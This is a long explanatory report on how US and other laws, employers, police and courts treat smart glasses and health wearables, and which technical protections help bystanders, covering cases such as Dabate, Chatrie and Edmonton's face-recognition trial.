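HIPAA stops applying once data no longer identifies anyone. A hospital can establish this by having an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. Alternatively, it can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, full-face photos, device serial numbers and dates more precise than a year, provided it doesn't know that the remaining data could identify someone.

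HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers works better for a table of diagnoses than for a week of movement data. It includes fingerprints, voiceprints and any other unique identifying characteristic, but does not mention gait or pulse. A hospital could therefore treat a wrist recording as anonymous even though researchers can narrow the search for its wearer to the top 1% of candidates. HIPAA's other method, in which an expert assesses the risk of identification, is safer for such data if the expert knows that research.

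The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers many apps and devices that HIPAA does not. It applies to electronic health records that can draw information from several sources and that a company manages mainly for the individual. Most fitness apps that sync with a watch fit this description. After a breach, the company must notify the people affected within 60 days. It must also notify the FTC and, if the breach affects 500 or more residents of one state, the media in that state.

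Under the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Health Breach Notification Rule, a breach includes sharing data without the person's authorisation, even if no hacker was involved. In 2023 the FTC used the rule against the maker of Premom, an ovulation-tracking app that it accused of passing users' health data to other companies. But the rule requires notice only after a breach, and it doesn't stop a company from collecting more data than it needs.

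Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, requires a company to get consent to collect health data beyond what is necessary for the service a person requested, separate consent to share it, and a signed authorisation to sell it. The law covers vital signs, reproductive health, and health information that software infers from other data, so it would cover a pregnancy flag that a model derives from step counts and resting heart rate.

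It also defines anonymous data more strictly than HIPAA's list does. Data counts as anonymous only if the company cannot reasonably link it to a person or their device and publicly promises not to try. A recording that once passed this test could fail it as re-identification software improves.

This health law may protect bystanders' faces better than Washington's biometric law. It counts face images as health data if software can extract an identifying template from them. People can sue under it, but only if they can show an injury to their business or property, which is difficult for someone whose face was scanned in the street by a stranger's glasses.

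Old recording laws sometimes apply to health data too. In August 2025, a San Francisco jury found that Meta had broken California's 1967 eavesdropping law by collecting what women typed into Flo, a period-tracking app. The verdict might not extend to sensor readings, because a temperature that a ring measures while its wearer sleeps may not be a form of communication the way a typed answer is.

### The bills of 2026

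Of the bills on smart glasses found in three states this year, only Louisiana's became law. No national rule requires wearables to have a recording light, according to Android Authority's *Lawmakers push for mandatory smart glasses recording lights*, so manufacturers could leave it out of future models.

Louisiana is a one-party consent state. Representative Laurie Schlegel proposed requiring everyone's agreement to a recording, but amended the bill so that the person recording only has to inform the others, as Piper Hutchinson reported for the *Louisiana Illuminator*. The law took effect on 1 August.

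The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 410* (2026) bars a participant in a direct conversation from using glasses to film and record it, or to transcribe it, without notifying everyone else taking part. The pick-up videos closely fit this description. The bill does not apply to phones or pendants, to background capture in public, or to someone who films a conversation without joining in. It also exempts recordings made in the wearer's own home or to preserve evidence, and the evidence exception could help someone documenting threats.

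A person who sues under the law must prove actual damages from intentional unlawful recording "and dissemination". On a literal reading, a woman secretly filmed by a man would have no claim if the video never left his phone. The legislature's digest has "or" instead of "and", but a court would normally follow the text of the law.

The law has no exception for disabled wearers. A deaf person whose glasses turn speech into captions might have to notify everyone they talk to. However, the law doesn't define "wearable eyeglass recording device", and it may not cover glasses that don't save what they capture.

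California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1130, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September. Sataua (2026), in *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules*, reports that the bill would have required, from 2028, a light, sound or other signal prominent enough to alert a reasonable person nearby. It would also have banned disabling the signal and made it a crime to use a wearable to record people without explicit consent in businesses where they reasonably expect privacy. Offenders could have faced up to a year in jail. The bill exempted some assistive uses.

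Newsom agreed that invasive uses call for legislation but objected that the bill would cover smartwatches and duplicate existing law. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, also argued that existing laws were enough. That argument is reasonable for the recording offence, since California already criminalises some recording in private places. But those laws don't require a warning signal, the part of the bill most likely to help someone who didn't know about the camera.

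Pennsylvania's House Bill 2603 would have required visible recording indicators, banned wearers from disabling them, and made retailers explain the state's recording laws to customers, according to Tech Newsday's *Pennsylvania bill would require smart glasses to display recording indicators* (2026). In October, a House committee advanced a bill that would have required such indicators and barred devices from using biometric data to identify anyone but the user, Sataua reports. That ban would have addressed NameTag directly. The legislative session has since ended, and unfinished bills must start again next year.

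The SECURE Data Act, a bill in Congress, would set a national consumer privacy standard, according to the Security Industry Association's *Federal Privacy and AI Bills Are Gaining Traction* (2026). It does not appear to have passed. A national standard would help people in states with no privacy law, but it could weaken protection in Illinois if it overrode that state's biometric law.

### Who is protected?

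| Law or situation | Who is protected | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent, non-intimate filming in public | Neither | Filming and posting are mostly lawful |
| All-party consent laws | Both | Only private conversations, in about a dozen states |
| Voyeurism and intimate-image laws | Both | Usually no help if the person is dressed |
| Illinois biometric law | Both | Unclear who collects a scan made on the wearer's phone |
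| Texas biometric law | Both | Only the attorney general can sue |
| Washington biometric law | Usually neither | Excludes data generated from photos and video |
| HIPAA | Usually neither | Rarely binds companies that sell devices to the public |
| FTC breach rule | Wearer | Requires notice after a breach |
| My Health My Data Act | Both | People who sue must show injury to business or property |
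| Consumer-deception law | Mainly the wearer | Bystanders rarely relied on the maker's promises |
| Louisiana's smart-glasses law | Bystander | Only people in conversation with the wearer, who must prove damages |
| The California and Pennsylvania bills | Neither | Not law |

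## When can employers, police and courts use wearables and their data?

Employers, police and courts have powers over people that private wearers and device makers lack. An employer can make a wearable a condition of the job, police can detain someone they identify with a camera, and a court can order a company to hand over years of readings.

### Amazon's glasses for delivery drivers

In October 2025 Amazon presented smart glasses that it was testing with delivery drivers in North America. The display shows walking directions, and the camera scans parcels and photographs them at the door as proof of delivery. A vest holds the battery and a camera button, according to Futurism. Amazon expects later versions to warn drivers about poor light, a pet in the yard or a parcel left at the wrong address.

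These functions could help drivers who now have to handle a phone and a parcel at once. Fortune (2025) cites an estimate of about 27 deliveries an hour. At that rate, if the glasses saved ten seconds per delivery, a driver would gain about 36 minutes in an eight-hour shift. Trans.INFO, a transport news site, warns that the company could use such savings to justify tighter delivery targets.

Inside Retail (2025) reports that drivers can refuse the glasses and that a hard-wired switch cuts off the cameras and microphone. A physical switch protects the driver better than a software setting, which an update could change. But the switch protects a customer who opens the door half-dressed only if the driver thinks to use it.

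It is less clear who can see the pictures. Amazon hopes to use the data drivers collect to improve later versions, but Futurism notes that the announcement did not discuss the ethical implications. Most of the drivers work for contractors, so both Amazon and a driver's direct employer could be interested in the footage.

A safety device can become a way to discipline workers, as with the AI cameras Amazon began installing in its vans in 2021. In Fortune (2023), a driver said people often failed the system's checks without knowing what they had done wrong. The article also cited a report that drivers could lose their jobs for too many violations.

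### Why consent at work is weak

When Amazon introduced the van cameras, *Vice* reported that drivers had to sign a biometric consent form or lose their jobs. Because drivers who needed the work had to sign, their signatures are not evidence that they accepted the cameras.

A voluntary programme has a milder version of the same problem. If nine of ten workers on a team wear a band, the manager knows who refused. A discount on health insurance also puts more pressure on a low-paid worker than on a well-paid one. In 2017 the EU's data-protection authorities concluded that employees given fitness bands by their employer could hardly ever freely consent to the employer seeing their health data. EU employers therefore usually need another legal basis for using the data. The AI Act also bans most emotion recognition at work, even if the employee consents.

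American law has no such general rule. Many states regulate particular monitoring technologies, and employers face stricter limits on monitoring staff abroad, according to Argento, Kelley and O’Brien in *EEOC Fact Sheet on Wearable Technologies Indicates Growing Concern over Employee Monitoring*.

In a December 2024 fact sheet, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), which enforces federal laws against discrimination at work, reminded employers that those laws apply to data from wearables, such as location, heart rate and fatigue. The law firm NT Lakis explains that collecting biometric data may count as a medical examination under the Americans with Disabilities Act. An employer can generally require current staff to have such an examination only if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Voluntary health programmes are an exception. The employer must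 keep medical results confidential.

In one of the fact sheet's examples, an employer infers a pregnancy from heart rate, temperature and fatigue, then dismisses the worker or puts her on unpaid leave. Apple's research suggests such an inference is feasible, though many of the workers flagged would not be pregnant. Discrimination law helps most after an employer has acted on the data, but the worker may never learn why she lost her shifts.

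It is unclear whether the fact sheet still represents the EEOC's view. After the change of administration in January 2025, the agency took down its guidance on AI in hiring. But the fact sheet never had the force of law, and the disability and pregnancy laws it was based on still apply.

### Do the devices make workers safer or healthier?

The evidence is better for warning devices than for wellness bands, and the strongest figures on fatigue come from dashboard cameras. In a 2017 Australian study led by Michael Fitzharris, an in-cab alarm cut truck drivers' fatigue events by 66%, and alerting the employer as well cut them by 95%. This supports letting an employer see some data, because someone can then tell a drowsy driver to stop. However, the study counted fatigue events, not crashes, and a wristband might detect drowsiness less well than a camera pointed at the eyes.

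Trials have found that clothing that vibrates when a worker bends too far reduces time spent in awkward postures. The trials were too small and short to establish whether it also reduces back injuries from lifting. Vendors advertise large falls in injuries, but companies often buy the devices after a bad year, when injuries would probably have fallen anyway.

In a randomised trial in Singapore, Eric Finkelstein and colleagues assigned 800 employees of 13 organisations to a control group or to receive a Fitbit, either alone or with rewards in cash or for charity. Some groups became more active, but after a year the researchers found no improvement in health outcomes such as weight or blood pressure. These results do not give employers a good reason to collect months of pulse and sleep data.

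A posture alarm can work without sending anything to a manager, and a fatigue alert can reach a dispatcher without creating a permanent record. Safety is therefore a reason to share some data at the moment of danger, but seldom a reason to store a history of each worker's physical data.

### Immigration agents in Meta glasses

On 30 June 2025, a US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) agent wore Meta's glasses at an immigration raid in Los Angeles. 404 Media could not confirm that the agent recorded anything (*A CBP Agent Wore Meta Smart Glasses to an Immigration Raid*). At a later raid in Charlotte, North Carolina, the glasses' capture light was clearly on, 404 Media reports in *Border Patrol Agent Recorded Raid with Meta’s Ray-Ban Smart Glasses*. Observers have seen Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents wearing the glasses in at least six states, according to Gioino (2026) in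 *DHS wants to build AI smart glasses using the facial recognition tech*.

CBP's rules already forbid this kind of recording. Agents may record enforcement encounters only with cameras the agency has issued, and may not film people for activity protected by the First Amendment, such as protest, without reasonable suspicion. Biometric Update's *CBP’s body-worn camera rules collide with consumer AI glasses* also reports that official footage goes to an approved system with access controls and audit logs. CBP keeps recordings with no value as evidence for up to 90 days, and keeps those in a case file for as long as it keeps the file, up to 75 years.

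A clip recorded on an agent's own glasses bypasses that system. The agent can delete it, post it or keep it, and a defence lawyer may never learn that it exists. In August 2026 ICE told all its employees not to wear Meta glasses or similar devices at work. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs both agencies, said it had "always" barred personally owned body cameras, according to Engadget's *ICE agents can't wear Meta glasses while they work, official memo warns* (2026). Agents had evidently worn the glasses anyway, so the rule's effect will depend on whether supervisors enforce it.

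Although DHS objects to private devices, its 2027 budget request includes $7.5 million for several enforcement technologies, including prototype smart glasses that would identify people in the field. The target date is September 2027, though a spokesperson said the department had committed no federal funds to smart glasses.

The glasses would work with Mobile Fortify, a phone app that agents already use to compare a face or fingerprints with government databases. One of these databases holds more than 270 million biometric records. Illinois and Chicago said in a lawsuit that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times since June 2025. Gioino reports that DHS acknowledges the people agents photograph may include US citizens.

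With glasses, an agent would not have to raise a phone to someone's face, and it would be practical to scan everyone at a protest instead of one person at a time. Representative Carlos Gimenez answered such concerns by saying that nobody in the street has an expectation of privacy. People in the street can expect to be seen, but seeing them does not normally tell an officer their names and immigration histories. Gioino also describes an ICE agent in Maine telling residents that their faces had been scanned and that they were now in a database as "domestic terrorists". DHS has denied keeping such a database, but the threat could discourage people from protesting even if it was false.

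### Edmonton's face-recognition trial

Police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing body cameras with face recognition on 3 December 2025. Up to 50 officers wore cameras made by the American company Axon. The purpose was to warn officers about people with safety flags or outstanding warrants for serious crimes, according to Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). The software ran whenever an officer was recording, but in a "Silent Mode" that gave the officer no alerts. Specially trained officers checked possible matches later. Police said they would delete the still images used for matching and keep the original video under their usual rules.

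The watch list had 6,341 people with flags such as "armed and dangerous" or "escape risk", and a separate list had 724 people with serious warrants, according to Police1's *Canada PD pilot program tests bodycams equipped with facial recognition technology*. Together, the lists cover up to 7,065 people. If the software made one false match per million comparisons, it would wrongly match about one in 140 people who were on neither list. If 50 officers each scanned 100 such people per shift, they would get about 35 false matches a day. The true error rate could be much lower or higher, especially in the dark and cold of December in Edmonton.

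Silent Mode sensibly ensured that nobody could be stopped because of a live error, but it also limits what the trial can establish. Reviewers can check whether the matches were right, but to find missed matches they would need to know which people on the list had walked past. The trial also cannot show how an officer would react to a false "armed and dangerous" alert, which may be the most dangerous part of the system.

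Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, objected that police had started the pilot without completing the required review. Police replied that they were required to submit a privacy assessment but not to wait for approval. McLeod answered that the law has "no exception" for pilots, according to Biometric Update. Her position is more persuasive, because people who walked past the cameras had their faces scanned whether or not the police called it a test. Canada has no equivalent of the EU's specific limits on live identification by police.

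Documents obtained by the broadcaster CBC later revealed that the matching software came from another company, Corsight AI. The documents also raised concerns about wording that could allow police to share sensitive data (Taproot Edmonton, *Headlines*, 2026). A fault stopped the matching for a week, and police asked for three more weeks, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, called the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada (Citizen Lab, *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams*, 2026).

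The head of the city's police commission said in April that a report would come before any further step. Police do not appear to have published results since, so there is no public figure for the cameras' accuracy.

### A victim's Fitbit in the Dabate trial

Connie Dabate was shot dead at her home in Ellington, Connecticut, on 23 December 2015. Her husband, Richard, told police that a masked intruder had killed her soon after she came back from the gym and had tied him to a chair. Her Fitbit recorded her moving about 1,217 feet (371 metres) between 9:18 and 10:05 that morning. Police estimated that the walk from her car to the basement where she died was no more than 125 feet.

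A jury convicted Richard Dabate of murder in May 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 65 years. Connecticut's Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2025. Besides the Fitbit data, the evidence included an email he had sent from the house when he said he was driving, and the fact that he had a pregnant girlfriend whom his wife apparently did not know about.

A 2018 review of 67 studies, led by Lynne Feehan, found that Fitbits met its standard for step-count accuracy only about half the time. They tended to count too few steps in controlled tests and too many in ordinary life. Distance estimates add another error because the software multiplies steps by an assumed stride length.

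None of this helps Dabate much. To fit his account, the recorded distance would have to be almost ten times too high, and the timing matters more than the distance. A tracker that miscounts steps by 20% can still show reliably that someone was walking at ten o'clock. The defence would need to show that the clock was wrong, or that something else moved the device or someone else was carrying it. Step data is much weaker evidence when a case depends on a small difference, such as whether a person walked 300 steps or 350.

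Pulse readings need more care. A 2020 Duke University study found that errors in several wearables' heart rate readings were about 30% higher during activity than at rest. Violence involves sudden movement, so the sensor may be least reliable during the event a court is examining. A loose strap can also end a recording, and some fitness bands have reported a pulse when wrapped around a roll of toilet paper.

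In a 2018 California case, Karen Navarra's Fitbit recorded her heart rate jumping, then falling rapidly, with no pulse after 3:28 p.m. A camera showed her stepfather's car at her house until 3:33. Police charged him with murder, but he died before trial, so no jury decided how much the readings proved. The readings were consistent with a killing at about that time, but they could not identify the killer without the footage of the car.

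Wearers can also use the data to support their own claims. In 2014 a personal trainer in Calgary used Fitbit records to support her claim that an accident had left her less active. But someone who relies on data from a few weeks may also have to disclose data from other weeks that weakens their case.

### What Chatrie changes

Police can read a wearable's data on the device or paired phone, or get it from the company that stores it. US police have generally needed a warrant to search an arrested person's phone since *Riley v. California* (2014), and the same reasoning should cover a watch. The wearer can also consent to a search, as can a dead victim's family in many cases.

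Under the third-party doctrine, which dates from the 1970s, people could not expect information they gave to a business to stay private from the government. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for days or months of phone-mast records, as the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains.

*Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, went further. After an armed robber took $195,000 from a Virginia credit union in 2019, police used a geofence warrant, which asks a company for every device in an area at a given time. Google first gave police records, without names, for 19 accounts within 150 metres of the building. Police then asked for more data on nine of the accounts, and finally for the names behind three, including Okello Chatrie's.

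The court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining his location history was a search under the Fourth Amendment, even though it covered only two hours and he had switched the feature on himself. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that users don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The justices did not decide whether this warrant was valid. They left lower courts to judge whether police had probable cause and had described the data specifically enough, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Chatrie may still lose, particularly since the trial judge found that the police acted in good faith.

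For wearables, the point about switching the feature on may matter most. A runner who records a route also chooses to send it to a company, and after *Chatrie* the government can't easily argue that this choice gave up the runner's privacy. But the ruling concerns phone locations. Courts could protect fitness band data less because people can more easily live without a band than a phone, or protect it more because a pulse is more intimate than a location.

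| Data | What US police probably need | How settled it is |
|---|---|---|
| Readings on an arrested person's watch or phone | A warrant or consent | Settled for phones |
| Phone location history held by a company | A warrant | Settled by *Chatrie*, except how broad the warrant may be |
| Routes from a watch or fitness app | A warrant | *Chatrie*'s reasoning fits, but courts have to apply it |
| Pulse and sleep readings held by a company | A warrant | No Supreme Court ruling |
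| Routes posted publicly | Nothing | Little dispute |

A search under a warrant can still point police to the wrong person. In 2019 Zachary McCoy, who tracked his bicycle rides with an app, rode past a burgled house in Gainesville, Florida, three times in an hour. A geofence warrant for Google's location data made him a suspect, and he had to hire a lawyer before police dropped him as one. Google has since moved location history onto users' phones, so it can no longer search everyone's records this way, but a fitness company that keeps routes on its own servers still could.

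The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so an employer or insurer in a civil lawsuit can ask a court to order disclosure without a warrant. *Chatrie* does not clearly stop a government agency from buying location data.

### When wearers film officials

Steve Mann, a pioneer of wearable cameras, popularised the word "sousveillance" for watching from below. Institutions already record the public, so people who record officials restore some balance. Darnella Frazier's phone video of George Floyd's killing in May 2020 shows why this can matter, because the Minneapolis police had first described his death as a medical incident.

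Official cameras can't fully replace bystanders' recordings, which don't depend on an agency's permission, because the agency controls the official footage. PBS News (2026) reports that ICE expected to equip every field officer with a body camera by the end of August 2026. It also reports that ICE's policy lets the agency's leaders withhold or delay video of deaths and serious injuries in custody. ICE says this protects investigations and privacy. The ACLU's Stanley (2026), in *ICE Agents to Wear Body Cameras But the Fix is In*, doubts that cameras on these terms will restrain the agents.

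Glasses have practical advantages for filming police. Officers can see that the wearer's hands are empty, and the glasses keep filming if the wearer has to step back. Discreet filming also has some legal protection in Massachusetts, because a federal appeals court in Boston held in 2020 that the state could not punish people for secretly recording police doing their job in public. However, a phone held up in plain sight may do more to make an officer behave.

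Recording government agents only partly offsets their power. An agent being filmed can usually still detain people and search government databases, while the wearer gains only a record. That is a good reason to judge recording by agents and recording by the public differently. A protester's glasses also film other protesters, and police may later obtain the footage with a warrant or find it online, where face recognition can identify the people in it. Wearers therefore have good reason to blur other people's faces before they publish.

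## Which protections for bystanders work?

Blurring strangers' faces before posting a video protects them, but only if the wearer takes the trouble to do it. Other protections rely on a bystander noticing something, a maker's design, or staff at a door. It helps to compare protections by whether they work without the wearer's goodwill, without effort from the bystander, and on glasses from other makers. Nothing in the table clearly meets all three criteria.

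| Protection | Without the wearer's goodwill? | Without effort from the bystander? | On other makers' glasses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording light that blocks the camera when covered | Yes, unless the wearer defeats it | No | No |
| Removing faces before an AI model gets the picture | Yes, but not in saved clips | Yes | No |
| Processing pictures on the glasses | Yes, but only against the company | Yes | No |
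| Software that learns what the wearer considers private | No | Yes | No |
| Glasses without a camera | Yes | Yes | No |
| App that detects nearby glasses | Yes | No | Some |
| Opt-out signal | Yes, if the glasses obey it | No | Only if makers agree |
| Ban at the door | Only if staff spot the glasses | Yes | Yes |

### Google's design

Google's new glasses, made with Samsung and the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster, go on sale on 10 December 2026 from $395. *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026) announced their privacy features in November. *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes what each feature should do.

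A recording light comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video to keep. If sensors detect that someone has covered or tampered with the light, the glasses should block recording. In general, a light sensor beside the lamp can detect a cover because the cover blocks daylight or reflects the lamp's own light, and a chip can detect a broken lamp because no current flows through the lamp. Someone might still defeat the current check by soldering in a part that draws the same current but stays dark.

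In July, Fortune reported that an update to Meta's second-generation glasses shuts off the camera if someone has destroyed the recording light, as well as if they have covered it. Meta rejected a shutter sound, arguing that one loud enough for people nearby to hear would not be practical.

Tamper detection stops a wearer from hiding the recording light but doesn't help a bystander see it. eWeek's *Google’s Android XR Glasses Add Tamper Detection, but Key Privacy Questions Remain* cites a 2025 study whose participants rated visual-only signals poorly for bystanders who were distracted or had limited sight. KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem* reports that Izadi suggested a visually impaired person's own glasses could tell them when someone nearby was recording. This would require the visually impaired person to buy camera glasses and keep the camera pointed at other people.

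Bystanders need to do less to benefit from Google's face redaction. When the wearer asks Gemini, Google's AI assistant, about the scene, the glasses should remove bystanders' faces before Gemini processes the picture. Google also keeps these pictures out of the wearer's Gemini history, AI training and advert targeting. Directional microphones focus on the wearer's voice by default. Bystanders get this protection even if the wearer never opens the settings, whereas Meta's new opt-out depends on the wearer finding it.

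KSL reports that redaction does not apply to photos and videos that the wearer saves. It would therefore not have hidden the faces of the women in the pick-up videos that the Sydney researchers studied. In *Google's Smart Glasses Could Fix A Major Privacy Issue For The Public*, Stinson (2026) goes too far in telling bystanders to "rest assured" about their privacy around these glasses. Redaction also disadvantages blind wearers, who presumably won't be able to use the glasses to find out whether the person opposite is smiling.

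Google's app store bans apps that change how the light behaves, livestream from the camera to social media or identify faces in real time. These rules would block the simplest way to copy the Harvard students' demonstration, but a wearer could still save a photo and upload it to a face search engine. Google set similar limits for its first glasses. In a letter to data-protection authorities, Google (2013) said it would not approve face-recognition apps for Glass at that time, and that the display had to stay active while the camera was recording.

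According to Pogorelec, Google's terms also require wearers to get permission before filming anyone, keep the camera off in sensitive places and leave the light uncovered. The company can deactivate a pair if its wearer ignores these rules, but only if it learns of the violation. A bystander who notices someone filming can't read a serial number off the glasses to report them. The EDPB has already warned companies not to leave their own duties to wearers.

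No independent test of these safeguards seems to exist yet. *Samsung and Google's Smart Glasses Are Meta's First Real Competition* (Pero, 2026) reports that the companies had not let reporters try on the glasses at earlier demonstrations. For *I tested Google's $395 Intelligent Eyewear smart glasses*, Brown (2026) had 30 minutes with finished pairs and found them "remarkably polished", but that was too little time to measure how often redaction misses a face. Pogorelec calls the tamper detection, redaction and voice focus "design intentions" and advises readers to test them before allowing the glasses near sensitive material. That caution is reasonable, since Hamburg's investigators defeated Meta's tamper detection.

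A maker can avoid most of these problems by leaving out the camera. Gizmodo describes the Even G2 smart glasses, which have a screen but no camera or speakers. Bystanders don't have to trust the wearer not to film them with the glasses, but the glasses can't read a letter aloud to a blind person.

### Can software hide the right things?

Blurring faces is harder in a video than in a single picture. Suppose software misses a face in 2% of frames. If someone asks an assistant about one picture, each face in it has a 2% chance of being left unblurred. A stranger who walks through a video for three seconds appears in about 90 frames. If each miss is independent, the chance that at least one frame shows the stranger's face unblurred is about 84%.

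In practice, misses come in clusters, for example while someone's head is turned, and software can fill short gaps by tracking the face from frame to frame. The true figure would therefore be lower. But one clear frame is enough for a face search, and blurring a face doesn't hide the person's clothes, tattoos or voice, so people who know them may still recognise them.

People also want to hide more than faces. For *EgoVeil* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), ten people wore Ray-Ban Meta glasses in daily life and each recorded at least 30 one-minute clips. They then marked whatever they wanted to obscure and explained why. Almost everyone would hide the security code on a bank card. Three were worried about names and addresses on parcel labels, while two did not mind sharing pictures of unopened parcels.

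EgoVeil therefore learns each wearer's preferences. One AI model describes each part of the picture without using any information about the wearer. A second compares the description with the wearer's earlier decisions, then keeps that part, masks it or prompts the wearer to decide. For each wearer, the researchers trained the software only on the other nine people, then tested it on that wearer's clips in the order they were recorded.

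The system masked 84.4% of the regions that wearers considered private and missed about one in six. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on private and harmless regions, was 91.9%, which implies that it left about 99% of harmless regions unmasked. It was therefore much more likely to expose a private region than to hide a harmless one. In a separate comparison, balanced accuracy was 56.6% with no record of the wearer's past decisions, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and 95.8% with the full record.

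Software that learns what to blur from the wearer's decisions could be better for the wearer than a fixed list. It is a weak protection for bystanders, because a wearer who never masks strangers at the gym will teach it to leave them visible, and the strangers can't correct it.

### Keeping pictures from the company

Answering every question on the glasses or phone would avoid sending pictures to a company's server, but the most capable models are too large to run on those devices. Encrypting the connection doesn't hide the pictures from the company, because its server can still read them. Researchers have therefore looked for something less revealing to send.

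*SAGE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the work of answering a question about a picture between the glasses and a larger model on a phone or server. The glasses shrink the picture to about 28,000 pixels, equivalent to a square 168 pixels wide, and a vision model turns it into many lists of 2,048 numbers. A small model then alters these lists to suppress private details while keeping what the larger model needs to answer the question. The glasses compress each list to 256 one-byte numbers and send only those, so the larger model does not receive the picture.

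The researchers ran the first part of SAGE on Mentra Live glasses. Preparing a picture took 9.7 seconds on average, compared with 16.0 seconds for an earlier protected system that used more detailed pictures. By a lenient measure, SAGE kept about 86% of the earlier system's answer quality. When the researchers asked the larger model for private details in the pictures, 10.9% of its answers contained them, almost the same as the 11.0% for the earlier system.

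Nearly ten seconds is a long wait for someone trying to identify an approaching bus, and the picture is so coarse that it probably works better for that task than for reading a bank letter. The remaining 11% also counts only what simple questions could extract, and a determined attacker might recover more. Still, the approach could have kept most of the intimate pictures from reaching reviewers in Nairobi. Google's Private AI Compute handles data on its servers more securely, but Pogorelec notes that it does not yet work with the glasses.

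None of this protects a bystander from the wearer, who can still save the clip and post it.

### Apps that detect nearby glasses

Yves Jeanrenaud built Nearby Glasses after reading reports of people secretly filming others with Meta's glasses. The Android app sends an alert when it detects what may be a pair of smart glasses, according to 404 Media's *This App Warns You if Someone Is Wearing Smart Glasses Nearby*. It works without cooperation from the wearer or the glasses' manufacturer.

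Tom's Guide's *This app warns you if someone nearby is wearing smart glasses* describes an app that looks for the glasses' Bluetooth signals. Bluetooth devices regularly broadcast short messages so that phones can find them, and these messages include a number that identifies the company. The app compares that number with those of known glasses makers. Users can choose how close a device must be to trigger an alert, but the app can only estimate the distance because walls and bodies weaken the signal.

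The number identifies the company but not the product, so virtual-reality headsets can set off false alarms, as Automated Home reports. *Are Those Smart Glasses Recording You?* notes that the app cannot detect whether the glasses are recording. If one pair in 20 is recording at a given moment, 19 out of 20 correct alerts will be for someone who isn't filming. On a full train, the user also has to guess which passenger triggered the alert.

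The app can also miss the people who most want to film in secret. Cheap spy glasses that save video to a memory card may not use Bluetooth at all, and a new maker's number may not be on the list. The app will reliably detect Meta's glasses, even when the wearer is a blind commuter. Jeanrenaud warns users not to harass people just for wearing smart glasses.

Google has considered sending alerts to nearby phones. Juston Payne, a product manager there, told CNN that it is hard to make them useful without flooding people with notifications, and that an alert can be "weirdly disempowering" if the person can't do anything about it. Calli Schroeder of EPIC said that people may not feel safe asking a stranger to stop, and that a worker may not want to confront their boss. EFF also notes that the bystander has to intervene, which can easily become confrontational.

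### Opt-out signals

An opt-out signal would spare bystanders that conversation. They might hold up a palm, wear a coded badge or set their phone to broadcast "do not record", and the glasses would stop recording or blur them. Researchers have proposed several such systems, including I-Pic and Cardea. However, Wang and colleagues note that devices can ignore the signals unless a mandatory standard requires makers to obey them.

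Detecting an opt-out signal can also reduce privacy. The camera has to be on to see a raised palm. If a phone broadcasts a refusal in a crowded café, the glasses have to determine which face belongs to the phone's owner. The most obvious way is to compare the faces with a template that the phone supplies, so people who object to face recognition might need to use it to opt out.

FacePET, an experimental device worn by the bystander, blinds cameras with infrared light, so it doesn't rely on the camera's maker. It could work against a hostile camera wearer, but the bystander has to put it on before the encounter, and cameras that filter out infrared light would be harder to blind.

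### Twelve protections, four trade-offs

After their survey, Wang and colleagues interviewed 20 people in China about 12 protections. Ten were researchers or designers who study how people use technology, and ten used camera glasses. The participants worked in pairs for about two hours, rating each protection on seven-point scales and then choosing protections for different kinds of places. Each of the four kinds of protection had its own trade-off.

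| Kind | Protections | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Telling bystanders | Ring of coloured lights; sounds and spoken announcements; outward-facing display; message to nearby phones | Visibility or disruption |
| Letting bystanders refuse | Hand gestures; markers on the body; broadcast preferences; permission requests by phone | Empowerment or burden |
| Acting automatically | Blurring faces; blocking recording in sensitive places | Protection or agency |
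| Tracing misuse | Watermarks that identify the device; alerts to people whose faces appear in uploads | Accountability or exposure |

A spoken announcement is easy to notice, but one user found it awkward to have a loud voice interrupt a photo. Subtle signals avoid that awkwardness but are easy to miss. Another user asked, "I know, but can I stop it?", which suggests that even a signal that works may not be enough without a way to stop the recording.

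Permission requests would give bystanders control. Users rated them 5.8 for privacy protection but only 2.6 for ease of use. One user imagined having to contact 100 people at a tourist site and missing the moment. Gestures were quicker, but another participant objected that they make the person being filmed do the work.

Blocking recording in sensitive places scored highest for protection, with 6.8 from the researchers and 6.0 from the users, but some participants saw mandatory limits as deliberately crippling the product. Automatic blurring also takes decisions away from the wearer. One user asked how the software would know whom to blur if the person he meant to film was at the edge of the picture.

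Watermarks could help trace an abusive video, but they would require owners to register under their real names, and one user said he probably wouldn't buy a device with that requirement. Platforms could alert people who appear in uploads, but those people would first have to provide their face data, which one researcher called "an extremely dangerous dataset".

The ratings need to be read with care because participants judged descriptions, pictures and mock-ups. The score for blocking recording in sensitive places therefore measures how good they thought it would be if it worked. In practice, GPS can't distinguish a changing room from a café on the floor above. The study also had no separate group of ordinary bystanders. Users rated the light ring's effectiveness at 5.7, while the researchers rated it at 3.9, perhaps because the ring restricts users so little.

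The preferences by place are more convincing because they make practical sense. For public places, 80% of both groups chose the light ring, and no users chose gestures. For sensitive places such as changing rooms, 60% to 70% chose automatic blocking. Wang and colleagues propose glasses that would switch protections depending on the setting, but have not built them. Such glasses would need more sensing to detect their location and perhaps how crowded it is.

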